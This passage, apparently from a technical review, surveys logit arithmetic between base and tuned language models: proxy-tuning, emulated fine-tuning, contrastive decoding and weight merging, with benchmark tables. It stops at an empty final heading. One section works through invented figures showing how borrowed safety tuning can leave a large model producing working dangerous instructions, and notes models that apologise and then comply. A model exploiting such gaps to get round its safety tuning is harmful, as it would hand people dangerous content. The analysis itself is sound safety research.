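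Mitchell and colleagues tested the trade-off between helpfulness and harm more directly by training two versions of Llama-2 7B with DPO, one only on preferences for helpful answers and the other only on preferences for harmless ones. They then combined the two models' implicit rewards, giving weight w to the first and 1 − w to the second. Varying w produced a smooth frontier, along which answers became more helpful as a larger share of them became harmful. Replacing the 7B base model with the 70B one improved the whole frontier, so answers were more helpful at the same level of harm.

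At the 7B scale, the base model has no influence on this frontier. Substituting the two implicit rewards into the formula gives

p0 × (p_help/p0)^w × (p_safe/p0)^(1−w) = p_help^w × p_safe^(1−w),

which is a geometric mixture of the two tuned models. The weight w therefore controls a trade-off between two kinds of tuning, not between tuning and the base model's coverage. The measurements also concern typical answers. A higher average helpfulness score doesn't tell us how well the mixture covers rare good answers.

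### Dividing by a small probability

A mixture of one base model and its tuned version divides by the base model's probability only when λ is above 1. The three-model formula divides by p0 at every positive α, because P0 comes from a different model and doesn't cancel it. The kind of failure seen with DeRa at extreme weights can therefore occur at α = 1.

For example, suppose all three models give an ordinary token a probability of 1/2. A rare name has a probability of 1/1,000 under the large base model, 1/1,000,000 under the small tuned model and 1/1,000,000,000 under the small base model. At α = 1, the ordinary token keeps a weight of 1/2. The rare name's probability under the large model is multiplied by the ratio of the two small models' probabilities, which gives it a weight of 1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1. It is now twice as likely as the ordinary token, even though no model gave it a probability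 above 1/1,000. Small models estimate such tiny probabilities poorly, and dividing one estimate by another can produce almost any ratio.

Liu, Sap and colleagues had guarded against this in DExperts by first discarding every token outside the base model's most likely 90%. The tuning difference could then reorder the remaining tokens but not restore discarded ones. Mitchell and colleagues tried a milder filter. They treated the formula at α = 1 as the small tuned model's probability multiplied by P0/p0, and set this ratio to 1 for tokens outside the small tuned model's most likely set. These tokens stay possible but get no boost from the large model.

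| Tokens that keep the ratio | Factual errors per prompt | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.300 | 66.8 |
| Most likely 95% | 0.289 | 67.0 |
| Most likely 90% | 0.352 | 67.2 |
| Most likely 80% | 0.348 | 67.0 |

Mitchell and colleagues describe the effect as a mild improvement in both measures, but factual errors increased in two of the three filtered versions. The other had about three fewer errors over 256 prompts. Exploding ratios therefore seem to have done little damage to the average answer. That is weak reassurance for a reference distribution, because an optimizer may select the rare outputs that barely affect an average.

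### Proxy-tuning

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, applied the same formula with α = 1 and tested it on standard benchmarks. They called it proxy-tuning. In their main experiment, the chat and base versions of Llama-2 7B steered the 13B and 70B base models. The 70B results were:

| Test | 70B base | 7B chat alone | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
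| AlpacaFarm (wins on open-ended instructions) | 3.7% | 82.5% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| GSM (arithmetic word problems) | 9.6% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| ToxiGen (toxic continuations; lower is better) | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 42.3% | 55.9% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
| TruthfulQA (answers both true and informative) | 53.9% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

The researchers report that proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the 70B base and chat models, averaged over the five tests. Results varied widely from test to test. Proxy-tuning closed about half of the gap in arithmetic and surpassed the 70B chat model on open-ended TruthfulQA. Much of the gain comes from the small chat model, which alone closes about 76% of the gap when scored in the same way.

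ToxiGen gives a model a list of hateful statements about a group and measures whether the model continues in the same way. The fall from 67.4% to 0.0% shows that the small model's refusals carry over to a much larger model. But the researchers always took the most likely next token, so the result doesn't measure how often sampled answers would be toxic.

On open-ended TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the proxy-tuned 70B model gave true answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the 70B chat model, though its answers were slightly less informative. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that changing a model's parameters can damage knowledge that steering its outputs leaves intact.

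They also varied α from 0.2 to 2.0 on this test. Truthfulness kept rising with α, but informativeness peaked at α = 0.4. Their explanation is that a little tuning helps the model address the question, while more makes it increasingly likely to decline. A refusal contains no falsehood, so it can raise truthfulness while lowering informativeness. This is the closest these experiments come to a trade-off between harm and coverage. The curves don't identify a best α, because that depends on how much a developer minds a false answer compared with a missing one.

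Proxy-tuning was less useful for programming. With a small Python-specialized model as the expert, the steered 13B and 70B models beat their base models on both coding benchmarks, but did worse than the small expert alone in three of the four cases. The researchers hypothesize that more general pretraining doesn't help much once a model has specialized. The small tuned model would usually have been the better reference for writing code, and it takes less compute to run.

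Another experiment shows how far α = 1 can move a large model. Liu, Han and colleagues trained a small expert on arithmetic solutions that end with four hash marks and the answer. The steered 13B and 70B models used this format in more than 99.7% of their solutions, although only the expert was trained on it. The researchers note that proxy-tuning can promote extremely unlikely tokens to the top of the distribution. This helps teach a format, but it means that α = 1 does not by itself ensure small density ratios relative to the large base model.

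### Sparse changes and other vocabularies

*Logit Grafting* reports that the tuning difference changed only 4–13% of generated tokens, mostly where many continuations were plausible. In mathematics, adding a 1.5-billion-parameter model's tuning difference to a 7B base model closed 84–92% of the accuracy gap to the fully tuned 7B model.

Such sparse changes can still make a whole answer far more likely, because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If steering doubles the probability of 40 tokens in a 1,000-token answer (4%) and leaves the others unchanged, the whole answer becomes about a trillion (2^40) times likelier. A density-ratio bound must be at least that large to allow such an answer.

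Adding logits normally requires the models to share a vocabulary. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, removed this restriction for models that use byte-pair encoding, the most common way of dividing text into tokens. Their program finds every valid token sequence that could cover the text so far, groups these sequences by the byte that would come next, and adds up the probabilities in each group. Models with different vocabularies can then all predict the next byte, usually one letter in English, so the proxy-tuning formula can be applied to bytes.

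The researchers used the tuned and base versions of OLMo2-1B, from the Allen Institute for AI, to steer Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta:

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B base | OLMo2-1B tuned | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (instructions) | 0.88% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 55.3% | 51.9% | 76.6% |
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 27.8% | 35.2% | 59.5% |

On AlpacaEval, the combination only matches the small tuned model, although Hayase and colleagues write that it consistently beats both that model and the base model. The large gains on the other two tests suggest that the 8B model had relevant abilities that it rarely used without tuning. Mixing by byte also means rescaling at every byte rather than every token, so the same three models and the same α can define a different distribution over answers from mixing by token.

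### Borrowed reasoning

In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) tried to transfer a more complicated behaviour, working through a problem at length and checking for mistakes. Their method, ThinkLogit, steers the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B with a 1.5B reasoning model and its base. The combination averaged 42.5% over six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, compared with 35.0% for the large model alone and 33.1% for the small reasoning model alone.

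This closed 45% of the gap to a version of the 32B model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, and 30% of the gap to one fine-tuned on 800,000. Steering with a 7B reasoning model worked much better on the two benchmarks where the researchers tried it. On one of them, the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, accuracy reached 35.8%, compared with 22.5% with the 1.5B model steering and 14.6% without steering. The researchers don't report the 7B model's own scores in this comparison, so it is unclear how much the 32B model contributed.

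One of their tests comes close to measuring coverage. They counted how often at least one of k sampled solutions to 2025 AIME problems was correct. Four samples from the steered model included a correct solution more often than 16 from the unsteered one. For this task, the borrowed difference made good answers easier to find, which is what Best-of-N optimization depends on. But the test stopped at 16 samples, so it doesn't show the effect on solutions that turn up once in thousands of attempts.

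In one failure, on a game about removing tokens from a pile, the steered model correctly worked out that 21 was a winning position, then listed it as a losing one. Because of this error, it missed a simple pattern and went back to checking positions one by one until it ran out of space. In another, on a geometry problem, it repeated the same derivation for over 1,000 tokens and then guessed. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to a conflict between the small model's push towards longer reasoning and the limits of the large model's knowledge. They suggest lowering α when the text starts to repeat.

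They also retrained the small model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from both models. This adapted its steering to the large model's mistakes and raised the overall gain to 24.2%. The training pairs all came from mathematics, and the improvement didn't extend to programming, where the score fell from 54.1% to 52.4%. The training worked well only when the pairs favoured correct solutions from both models. On one benchmark, when the pairs favoured only the large model's correct solutions, the combination scored 51.9%, below the unsteered model's 57.2%.

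### Why borrowed tuning is harder to trust

The large base model P0 has an exponent of 1 in Gα for every value of α. If the small model's tuning changed the probabilities of two answers by the same factor, their ratio is therefore the same under Gα as under P0. This helps coverage because a rare proof that only the large model can produce may survive, but a harmful answer that only it can produce may survive too, which is the main problem for safety.

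Suppose someone asks for dangerous instructions. The small base model usually gives vague ones and almost never gives instructions that would work. Tuning teaches it to refuse instead of giving the vague instructions, but it leaves the probability of working ones unchanged because they hardly ever came up during training. The large base model can write working instructions easily. With invented figures, α = 1 gives:

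| Answer | Small base | Small tuned | Large base | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 10.0% | 98.9% | 10.0% | 70.9% |
| Vague instructions | 89.9% | 1.0% | 50.0% | 0.4% |
| Working instructions | 0.1% | 0.1% | 40.0% | 28.7% |

A safety test of the small tuned model would find working instructions in one answer out of 1,000, but the combination gives them in more than one out of four. Tuning the large model directly could have penalized such answers, because they would often have appeared in its own samples.

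The filter that Mitchell and colleagues tested would help here. If we treat each answer as a single token and keep the ratio only for the small tuned model's most likely 95%, working instructions stay at 0.1%. But the filter doesn't distinguish harmful knowledge from useful knowledge, so it would equally suppress a correct answer that is unlikely under the small model but not under the large one.

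In this example, neither the large base model nor the small tuned model gives a useful bound on the combination's harm rate. The combination makes no answer more than about 7 times likelier than the large base model does, but 90% of the base model's answers are already harmful. The small tuned model gives harmful answers only 1.1% of the time, but the combination makes working instructions 287 times likelier than that model does. When a developer has the large model's own tuned version, λ = 1 gives that model exactly, and the developer can measure its harm rate directly. With borrowed tuning, α = 1 gives a new distribution, whose harm rate can't be inferred from either the small tuned model or the large base model.

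Chijiwa and colleagues prove a partial guarantee under two assumptions. The KL divergence from the original base model to its replacement is at most ε, and the exponentiated reward never exceeds its average by more than a fixed factor. For an implicit reward, the second assumption is a bound on the ratio of p1 to p0. The KL divergence between the original tuned model and the combination is then at most a constant times √ε, for small ε. This supports the method when the two base models are nearly the same. The guarantee weakens as the models differ more, but people borrow tuning for a larger model because it differs from the small one.

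The guarantee also covers only a single prediction, such as one token, and divergences add up over a long answer. Even a small divergence over the whole answer would not bound the cost, because a small divergence can still allow large density ratios.

*ALIGNBEAM* (2026), a later paper on transferring safety, describes a method that mixes in the logits of an aligned anchor model for only the first few tokens of an answer. It reports that the anchor, rather than the mixing settings, limits the method's safety. It also describes models that begin with an apology and then comply once the mixing stops. Extending the mixing to 20 tokens reduced this problem in one mathematics model but didn't eliminate it.

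Raising α does not always reduce harm. By the same calculation as for λ, expected harm changes with α at a rate equal to the covariance, under Gα, between harm and the small pair's implicit reward t. In the example above, refusals have a much higher t than working instructions, so raising α to 2 cuts the share of working instructions to about 4%. If tuning had favoured working instructions over refusals, perhaps by rewarding detailed answers, raising α would have made them more common. A developer can tell which case applies only by sampling from the combination on prompts where the large model can do things that the small one can't.

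## Contrastive decoding: subtracting a weaker model and excluding unlikely tokens

Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning subtract a small base model's logits to isolate what tuning changed. Contrastive decoding needs no tuned model, and it subtracts a small model to avoid that model's failures. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) observed in *Contrastive Decoding* that common failures of language models, such as repetition and drifting off topic, are worse in small models than in large ones, so they looked for text that is much more likely under a strong model than under a weak one.

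### The score and the cutoff

Given the text so far, each possible next token x gets the score

log p_strong(x) − log p_weak(x),

but only if it passes a cutoff:

p_strong(x) ≥ δ × (the strong model's probability for its top token).

Li and colleagues set δ to 0.1, and two of the comparison methods in *LoopCD* (2026) still use that value. A text's score is the sum of its tokens' scores.

An example adapted from Li and colleagues' original paper shows why the method needs the cutoff. Suppose a text about Barack Obama has just mentioned Hawaii and continues "He was born in". The probabilities for "NetMessage", a scrap of computer code, are from the paper, and the other probabilities are invented.

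| Next token | Strong model | Weak model | Ratio | Score | Passes the cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 66% | 89% | 0.74 | −0.30 | Yes |
| 1961 | 30% | 10% | 3 | 1.10 | Yes |
| August | 4% | 1% | 4 | 1.39 | No |
| NetMessage | 3 in a billion | 8 in 100 trillion | 37,500 | 10.5 | No |

Without the cutoff, "NetMessage" has the highest score by a wide margin, for the same reason that proxy-tuning can promote a rare name to which every model assigns a low probability. With the cutoff, a token needs a probability of at least 6.6% under the strong model. Only "Hawaii" and "1961" qualify, and "1961" scores higher. The cutoff also removes "August", although "August 1961" is correct and "August" scores higher than "1961".

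The cutoff also preserves tokens that both models predict with near certainty. The tokenizer in the original experiments splits "unicorn" in two, and after the first half both models give the second a probability of about 99%. The second half therefore scores almost zero, lower than many bad continuations. The cutoff leaves it as the only candidate, because all the other tokens share the remaining 1%. With δ = 0.1, the same thing happens whenever the top token's probability exceeds 1/1.1, or about 91%.

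### Early results

Li and colleagues subtracted OPT-125M from OPT-13B, a model about a hundred times larger, and GPT-2 small from GPT-2 XL. They gave the models the first 32 words of news stories, Wikipedia articles and fiction, and generated 256 more tokens. They compared the results with those of nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, here 95%. Human raters judged the contrastive text more coherent 2.6 times as often as they judged the nucleus-sampled text more coherent. For fluency the ratio was 1.4, and for stories by GPT-2 XL the raters more often preferred nucleus sampling. With that model, its contrastive stories also had less varied wording.

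Removing the cutoff ruined the text. MAUVE, a measure of how closely a set of texts resembles human writing, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the idea to problem solving with a slightly different formula:

(1 + γ) × strong logits − γ × weak logits.

This is DeRa's formula with λ = 1 + γ, with the strong model replacing the tuned model and the weak model replacing the reference. The researchers subtracted a 1.5-billion-parameter model from LLaMA-65B. On GSM8K's word problems, accuracy rose from 51.0% without subtraction to 57.7% at γ = 0.25, then fell to 44.6% at γ = 1. At their usual setting of γ = 0.5, the method slightly reduced accuracy on factual questions and bare arithmetic. Subtracting a 7-billion-parameter model instead made the word-problem results worse, so the method depends on choosing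 a weak model that makes mistakes the strong model should avoid.

### From a search to a distribution

The original method uses beam search instead of sampling. Beam search extends several partial texts at once (five in these experiments), keeps the five with the best scores and repeats. Running it again on the same prompt produces the same text, so all the probability is on one text. Such a distribution is useless as a reference because best-of-N would draw N identical answers and a quantilizer would have only one answer available.

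Turning the scores into probabilities requires decisions that a search does not, such as how to scale the scores. Doubling every score leaves the ranking of texts unchanged, so a search finds the same text. But doubling the scores before applying softmax squares the ratios between the tokens' probabilities.

Li and colleagues tried the simplest version, applying softmax to the scores of the tokens that pass the cutoff. Each token's probability is then proportional to p_strong/p_weak, which gives "1961" 80% in the example. O'Brien and Lewis's formula makes it proportional to

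p_strong × (p_strong/p_weak)^γ,

which gives "1961" only 48% at γ = 0.5. As γ grows without limit, this distribution puts everything on the token with the highest ratio, which is the original score's first choice. *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (2026) writes the same distribution with a normalizer for each token, and notes that a program can apply the cutoff, rescale and still have a valid distribution to sample from.

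Contrastive decoding behaves differently with sampling than with beam search. In Li and colleagues' test with GPT-2 XL, sampling lowered MAUVE from 0.92 to 0.85, and raters found the text less fluent. O'Brien and Lewis had more success when they sampled 20 solutions to each word problem and took the most common answer. Accuracy was 74.0% with contrastive decoding and 68.0% without it. Because results from beam search don't carry over to sampling, a developer who wants a reference distribution has to choose the formula, γ, the cutoff and the sampling temperature, and then test that combination.

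With p_strong in the formula, the "NetMessage" problem still occurs, but only at larger values of γ. With no cutoff, the token's probability in the example is below 0.0001% at γ = 0.5, 0.007% at γ = 1, and 53% at γ = 2.

Recent methods use much larger exponents. In *DoubtLess*, Luo and Chen (2026) run a small reasoning model twice, first with an instruction to be brief and then with an instruction to double-check everything. They subtract the second run's logits from the first's and add five times the difference to a large model's logits. At their sampling temperature of 0.6, a token that is twice as likely under the first instruction as under the second becomes about 320 times more likely relative to a token on which the two runs agree. A cutoff limits this effect by first removing every token outside the large model's own set of likely tokens, so the small model can only reorder the rest.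 With Qwen3-32B as the large model, the method shortened the reasoning by 31% across seven benchmarks, while accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.9%, which Luo and Chen treat as negligible.

### What the cutoff removes

A token that fails the cutoff has probability zero, and so does every answer that contains it at that position. No later optimizer can recover such an answer. Quantilizers and KL-penalized optimizers only multiply P(y) by a finite number, which leaves zero at zero, and Best-of-N never samples the answer, however large N is. Sometimes another wording passes the cutoff, as "1961" does in the example, but an unusual step in a proof may have no likelier equivalent.

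The losses compound over a long answer. If the cutoff removes tokens worth 1% of the strong model's probability at each of 500 positions, only 0.99^500, or 0.7%, of the answers that the strong model would have written remain possible. A single position can lose much more than 1%. Suppose the top token has a probability of 1% and a thousand others have 0.099% each. With δ = 0.1, all thousand fall just below the cutoff, which removes 99% of the probability. Nucleus sampling at 95% removes at most 5% per position, though that also compounds.

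The cutoff is there because many of the answers it removes are nonsense. But *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) reports that language models don't reliably rank valid tokens above invalid ones. Any rule that keeps only the top-ranked tokens must therefore either exclude some valid tokens or keep some invalid ones.

Setting the probability of unlikely tokens to zero also blocks harmful answers that depend on them, but which tokens count as unlikely depends on the model used to set the cutoff. In the locked car example, "Smash" is the base model's top token, so a cutoff based on the base model can never remove it. A cutoff based on the tuned model would be 7.3% and would remove it, because that model gives it only 0.2%. The same cutoff would also remove any good opening that tuning had made equally rare.

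Experiments show that the cutoff can strongly affect how models answer questions about images. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) describes a model asked whether a picture contains a mobile phone. The model assigns a probability of 91.2% to "No" and 8.8% to "Yes". The cutoff is 9.12%, so it removes "Yes" and the model always answers "No". "No" was correct here, but the cutoff would have removed a correct "Yes" in the same way.

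*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how often captions mention objects that aren't in the image. The contrastive method in the table below subtracts the logits that the same model produces for a blurred, noisy version of the image.

| Method, with the model LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Captions with an invented object |
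|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4% |
| Contrast and cutoff | 57.2% |
| Cutoff alone | 53.4% |
| Random noise in place of the contrast, and cutoff | 51.4% |
| Always the likeliest token | 50.0% |

The cutoff helped by making sampling more like always picking the most likely token, but the contrast cancelled most of that benefit. Always picking the most likely token is sensible when a question has one obvious answer, but it never produces any alternatives.

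Contrastive decoding has helped more with text alone. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) describes training small models on a mixture of 70% real and 30% generated text. The generator was a 100-million-parameter model, and the weak model was an early checkpoint from the same kind of training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new text, so lower is better. The entity-tracking test checks whether a model can follow changes in the things a text describes.

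| Generated text added to training | Perplexity | Entity tracking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.46 | 27.8% |
| Plain samples | 23.56 | 28.1% |
| Samples with the cutoff alone | 24.33 | 25.5% |
| Samples with contrast and cutoff | 23.73 | 30.4% |

The contrast improved entity tracking, and the cutoff alone made it worse. The comparison somewhat overstates the contrast's benefit, because the researchers chose this weak model as the best of several. Plain samples were still slightly better for perplexity and a grammar test. The cutoff alone also lost most of the perplexity improvement that plain samples gave, as one would expect if unlikely tokens carry useful information about language. The researchers warn that the cutoff may under-represent rare constructions, but they didn't measure this directly.

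### A gentler remedy

The filter that Mitchell and colleagues tested for emulated fine-tuning avoids zeros, because it leaves unlikely tokens at the small tuned model's own probability before rescaling. The same idea works with O'Brien and Lewis's formula, by setting the ratio p_strong/p_weak to 1 for every token that fails the cutoff. At γ = 1, the example becomes:

| Next token | Zero below the cutoff | No adjustment below the cutoff |
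|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 35.2% | 34.2% |
| 1961 | 64.8% | 63.0% |
| August | 0 | 2.8% |
| NetMessage | 0 | 2 in a billion |

The probability of "NetMessage" stays negligible, and "August" can still be sampled. If a later quantilizer with q = 0.01 gave the highest scores to answers that begin with "August", those answers could fill the entire top 1% from which it samples. Harmful answers that begin with an unlikely token can also still be sampled, because this remedy no longer sets their probability to exactly zero.

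It also needs a formula that multiplies the ratio by a model's probability. Li and colleagues' original score is only the ratio, so setting the ratio for "NetMessage" to 1 would give it more weight than "Hawaii", whose ratio is 0.74.

### Subtraction and interpolation

O'Brien and Lewis's formula and the mixture Pλ are easy to confuse because both give two models' logits weights that add up to one. For λ between 0 and 1, the mixture ranges from the base model to the tuned model, and neither weight is negative. O'Brien and Lewis's formula gives the strong model's logits when γ = 0 and moves away from the weak model's logits as γ grows.

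With equal weights on the two models in the example, "August" has a value of 2% before rescaling and "NetMessage" has about 1.5 in 100 billion. Each value lies between the two models' own probabilities, as it must when both weights are positive. With a negative weight, a token's value can exceed both probabilities, which is why contrastive decoding needs a cutoff and interpolation doesn't.

Subtraction and interpolation can use the same two models for opposite purposes. In *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026) subtract a base model's log-probabilities from those of its tuned version. This scores each token by the implicit reward of tuning, log(P1/P0), and they pick the highest-scoring token that passes a cutoff set by the tuned model. Models trained on the resulting answers won more comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 than models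 trained on the tuned model's ordinary answers, in all nine combinations of teacher and student. The researchers attribute this to suppressing the knowledge that the base and tuned models share and keeping only the habit of following instructions. Mixing in a base model for its coverage is meant to preserve that knowledge. They didn't assess whether the answers were harmful.

When the two models are base models of different sizes, raising γ can make harm much worse, because the contrast favours whatever the larger model does better. In the earlier example of a request for dangerous instructions, the large base model gave working instructions 40% of the time and the small one 0.1%. If we treat each type of answer as one token, O'Brien and Lewis's usual setting of γ = 0.5 raises the large model's share to 94%. The cutoff doesn't prevent this, because all three types of answer are common enough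 under the large model to pass it.

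## Measured calibration and diversity between base and tuned checkpoints

The main reason to mix in a base model is to keep good answers that tuning has made rare. Researchers have measured what mixing preserves at intermediate settings, but they use "coverage" and related words for at least three different things. Variety is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when a calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 70%, it is right 70% of the time. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

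A model can do well on one measure, such as calibration, diversity or accuracy, and badly on another. Ten different wrong answers are diverse but inaccurate. A model that assigns 25% probability to each option in a four-option test is perfectly calibrated, but it is only guessing. A model that gives the same correct answer ten times has no diversity, but optimizing it for accuracy would leave little to improve.

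Only Pass@k measures what matters for a quantilizer, and the natural choice of k is 1/q. If correct answers have probability p, a quantilizer can raise that probability to at most p/q, capped at 1. Pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which for k = 1/q is always between 63% and 100% of the quantilizer's limit. For q = 0.01, a developer should therefore measure Pass@100. If one answer in 5,000 is correct, Pass@100 is 1.98% and the quantilizer's limit is 2%.

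### Merging pretrained and instruction-tuned weights

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, interpolated between the weights of the published base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5. They built merged models at λ from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and later did the same with Llama-3.1-8B. Their main method follows an arc between the two sets of weights, but interpolating along a straight line gave similar results on most tests.

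They measured accuracy on several benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, and IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as a minimum word count. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that is always 90% confident and right 60% of the time has a calibration error of 0.30.

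Instruction tuning made the models far too confident. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, Gemma-3-12B's accuracy hardly changed (34.7% to 33.6%), but its calibration error rose from 0.05 to 0.60 and its average confidence from about 40% to over 90%. This matters for coverage when the model's top option is wrong, because the other three options average 20% each at 40% confidence but little more than 2% each at 93%.

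Merging recovered part of this loss. For Gemma-3-12B the results were:

| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro calibration error | IFEval | Hardest MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.22 | 40.7% | 38.8% |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.35 | 55.5% | 48.5% |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 55.1% |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 55.8% |

The best merge beat both of its parent models on MMLU-Pro accuracy, by 1.9 and 4.4 percentage points. The Gemma-3-27B merge at λ = 0.5 beat its parents by 2.5 and 4.1 points. But no Gemma or Qwen merge in the full results was as well calibrated on MMLU-Pro as its base model. Hu and colleagues say their best merges beat the tuned model on both accuracy and calibration, which is true for this benchmark. The same merge at λ = 0.4 followed instructions only about half as often as the tuned model.

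For Gemma-3-12B, λ = 0.9 is a safer compromise, since it improves accuracy and calibration on MMLU-Pro and lowers IFEval and MATH by about one point each. This doesn't hold for the other families. At λ = 0.9, IFEval fell from 71.4% to 56.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 73.0% to 39.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Such large drops between λ = 1 and λ = 0.9 are odd, because most scores change gradually elsewhere. If the researchers prompted the tuned models as chatbots and the merges as base models, some of the drop would come from the prompts.

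The best λ also varies across models and benchmarks. Hu and colleagues write that it settles around 0.4 to 0.5 for larger models on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and that 0.5 is a good default. In their full results, the best value on GPQA was 0.2 for the 12B Gemma model and 0.7 for the 27B. On MMLU-Pro, it was 0.7 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.9 for Qwen2.5-3B.

Two other tests come closer to open-ended writing. NoveltyBench asks for several answers to prompts such as a request for a short poem, and counts how many are really different. Some Gemma-3-12B merges gave answers that were highly useful and more varied than the tuned model's. SimBench tests how well a model predicts the spread of answers a group of people would give. The best merge scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the tuned model. None of these tests measures the chance of finding a rare correct answer in many attempts.

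### Averaging weights and averaging logits

These results don't transfer directly to Pλ, because averaging weights can give different logits from averaging the logits themselves. Suppose a network computes a logit by multiplying two weights, which are 1 and 3 in the base model and 3 and 1 in the tuned model. Both models give a logit of 3, so mixing their logits gives 3 at every λ. Averaging their weights equally makes both weights 2, which gives a logit of 4.

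The two methods nearly agree when tuning changes the weights very little, because the logits then change almost linearly with λ. The gap grows with larger changes, sometimes quickly beyond λ = 1. In the example, λ = 2 gives weights of 5 and −1 and a logit of −5, while mixing the logits gives 3. Hu and colleagues found that Gemma-3-12B collapsed when they extrapolated its weights. IFEval fell from 75.4% at λ = 1.1 to 10.3% at λ = 2, and accuracy on the hardest MATH problems fell from 55.1% to 0.6%. Extrapolating logits to λ = 2 improved some of the models in the DeRa experiments, though those experiments used different models and tests.

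A merged model is also harder to reason about. It can produce logits that neither original model produces, so the 1/Z limit on the probability a geometric mixture can assign to an answer doesn't apply to it.

Liu and colleagues compared averaging weights with averaging logits in their DeRa experiment, using only one pair of Zephyr-7B models and one benchmark, MT-Bench. Averaging weights took less compute because only one network has to run, but it scored worse than averaging logits.

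The appendix to the DeRa paper also has evidence that an intermediate penalty strength can produce a better model than either the fine-tuned model or its DPO version. The model retrained at the strength corresponding to λ = 0.5 averaged 61.6% over six benchmarks, compared with 59.8% and 59.2% for the two original models. On GSM8K's word problems, it scored 30.0%, while the fine-tuned model scored 36.5% and the DPO model 12.7%. It also kept most of DPO's improvement on TruthfulQA, scoring 54.7%, compared with 43.6% before DPO and 57.5% after it.

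### Combining models word by word

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, measured the trade-off between variety and quality when two models write an answer together. They first sampled ten answers per prompt from Llama-3-8B and ten from its tuned version. The base model's answers fell into an average of 8.1 groups with different meanings, and the tuned model's into 2.6. But a reward model scored the tuned model's answers 7.6 on average, and the base model's 1.3.

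The BACo method switches between the base and tuned models instead of averaging them. At the start of each word, a rule decides which model generates it. The most successful rule uses the tuned model for punctuation and formatting. Elsewhere, it uses the base model when the base model's most likely token has a probability below a threshold. Many continuations are plausible at these points, so the text can vary. Raising the threshold gives more of the text to the base model.

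Wang and colleagues use "Coverage" in another sense, for the area under the curve of variety against quality as the threshold changes. Averaged over three datasets, BACo scored 0.40 and the best alternative scored 0.26. Sampling the tuned model alone at different temperatures still supplied more of the best trade-offs overall (39%, compared with BACo's 33%), but BACo supplied more when the researchers counted only differences in meaning. On NoveltyBench, human raters found BACo's answers more varied than the tuned model's for 79% of prompts and rated their quality 4.0 out of 5, compared with 2.8.

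The base model was essential to this result. Applying the same rule to two tuned models gave an area of only 0.01 on NoveltyBench, compared with 0.47 for the base and tuned pair.

Wang and colleagues also tested simpler combinations on NoveltyBench. Taking half of the answers from each model, which is an arithmetic mixture of whole answers, supplied 3.6% of the best trade-offs. A method they call a logit ensemble supplied none. It is unclear whether this result counts against mixing logits, because they describe the method as merging the models' next-token probabilities. If this means averaging them, the method is an arithmetic mixture at each token, equivalent to sampling each token from one of the models picked at random.

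BACo's random rule does almost that, and its area was 0.45, close to the best rule's 0.47. The random rule had some advantages, since the tuned model always wrote the first token and decided when the answer could end. The researchers also tried it with many probabilities of picking the base model. They report no area for the logit ensemble, which suggests they tested it at only one weight. A fair test of Pλ would vary λ in the same way.

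*To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) weights a base model and a tuned guide by their confidence. It averages their probabilities wherever the base model's top token has a probability below 0.4. The guide's weight is its own top probability divided by the sum of both models' top probabilities, plus a small bonus if the base model also supports the guide's choice. If the top probabilities are 0.9 for the guide and 0.3 for the base model, the guide's weight is at least 0.75.

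Gan and colleagues' method improved results by up to 50% for pairs of models that had worked badly together under an earlier method, which accepted the guide's token. But Hu and colleagues found that tuned models can be over 90% confident on questions that they get right only a third of the time, so a rule based on confidence may give the tuned model too much weight where the base model's alternatives are useful. Gan and colleagues' method also always picks the most likely token, so it doesn't produce a distribution that an optimizer could sample from.

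*Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* (2025) describes switching between pretrained and tuned versions of a model over longer segments. A separate model learns from the results of past choices which version should write the next segment. Various ways of combining models beat the individual models on 16 of 18 tasks.

### The chance of finding a good answer

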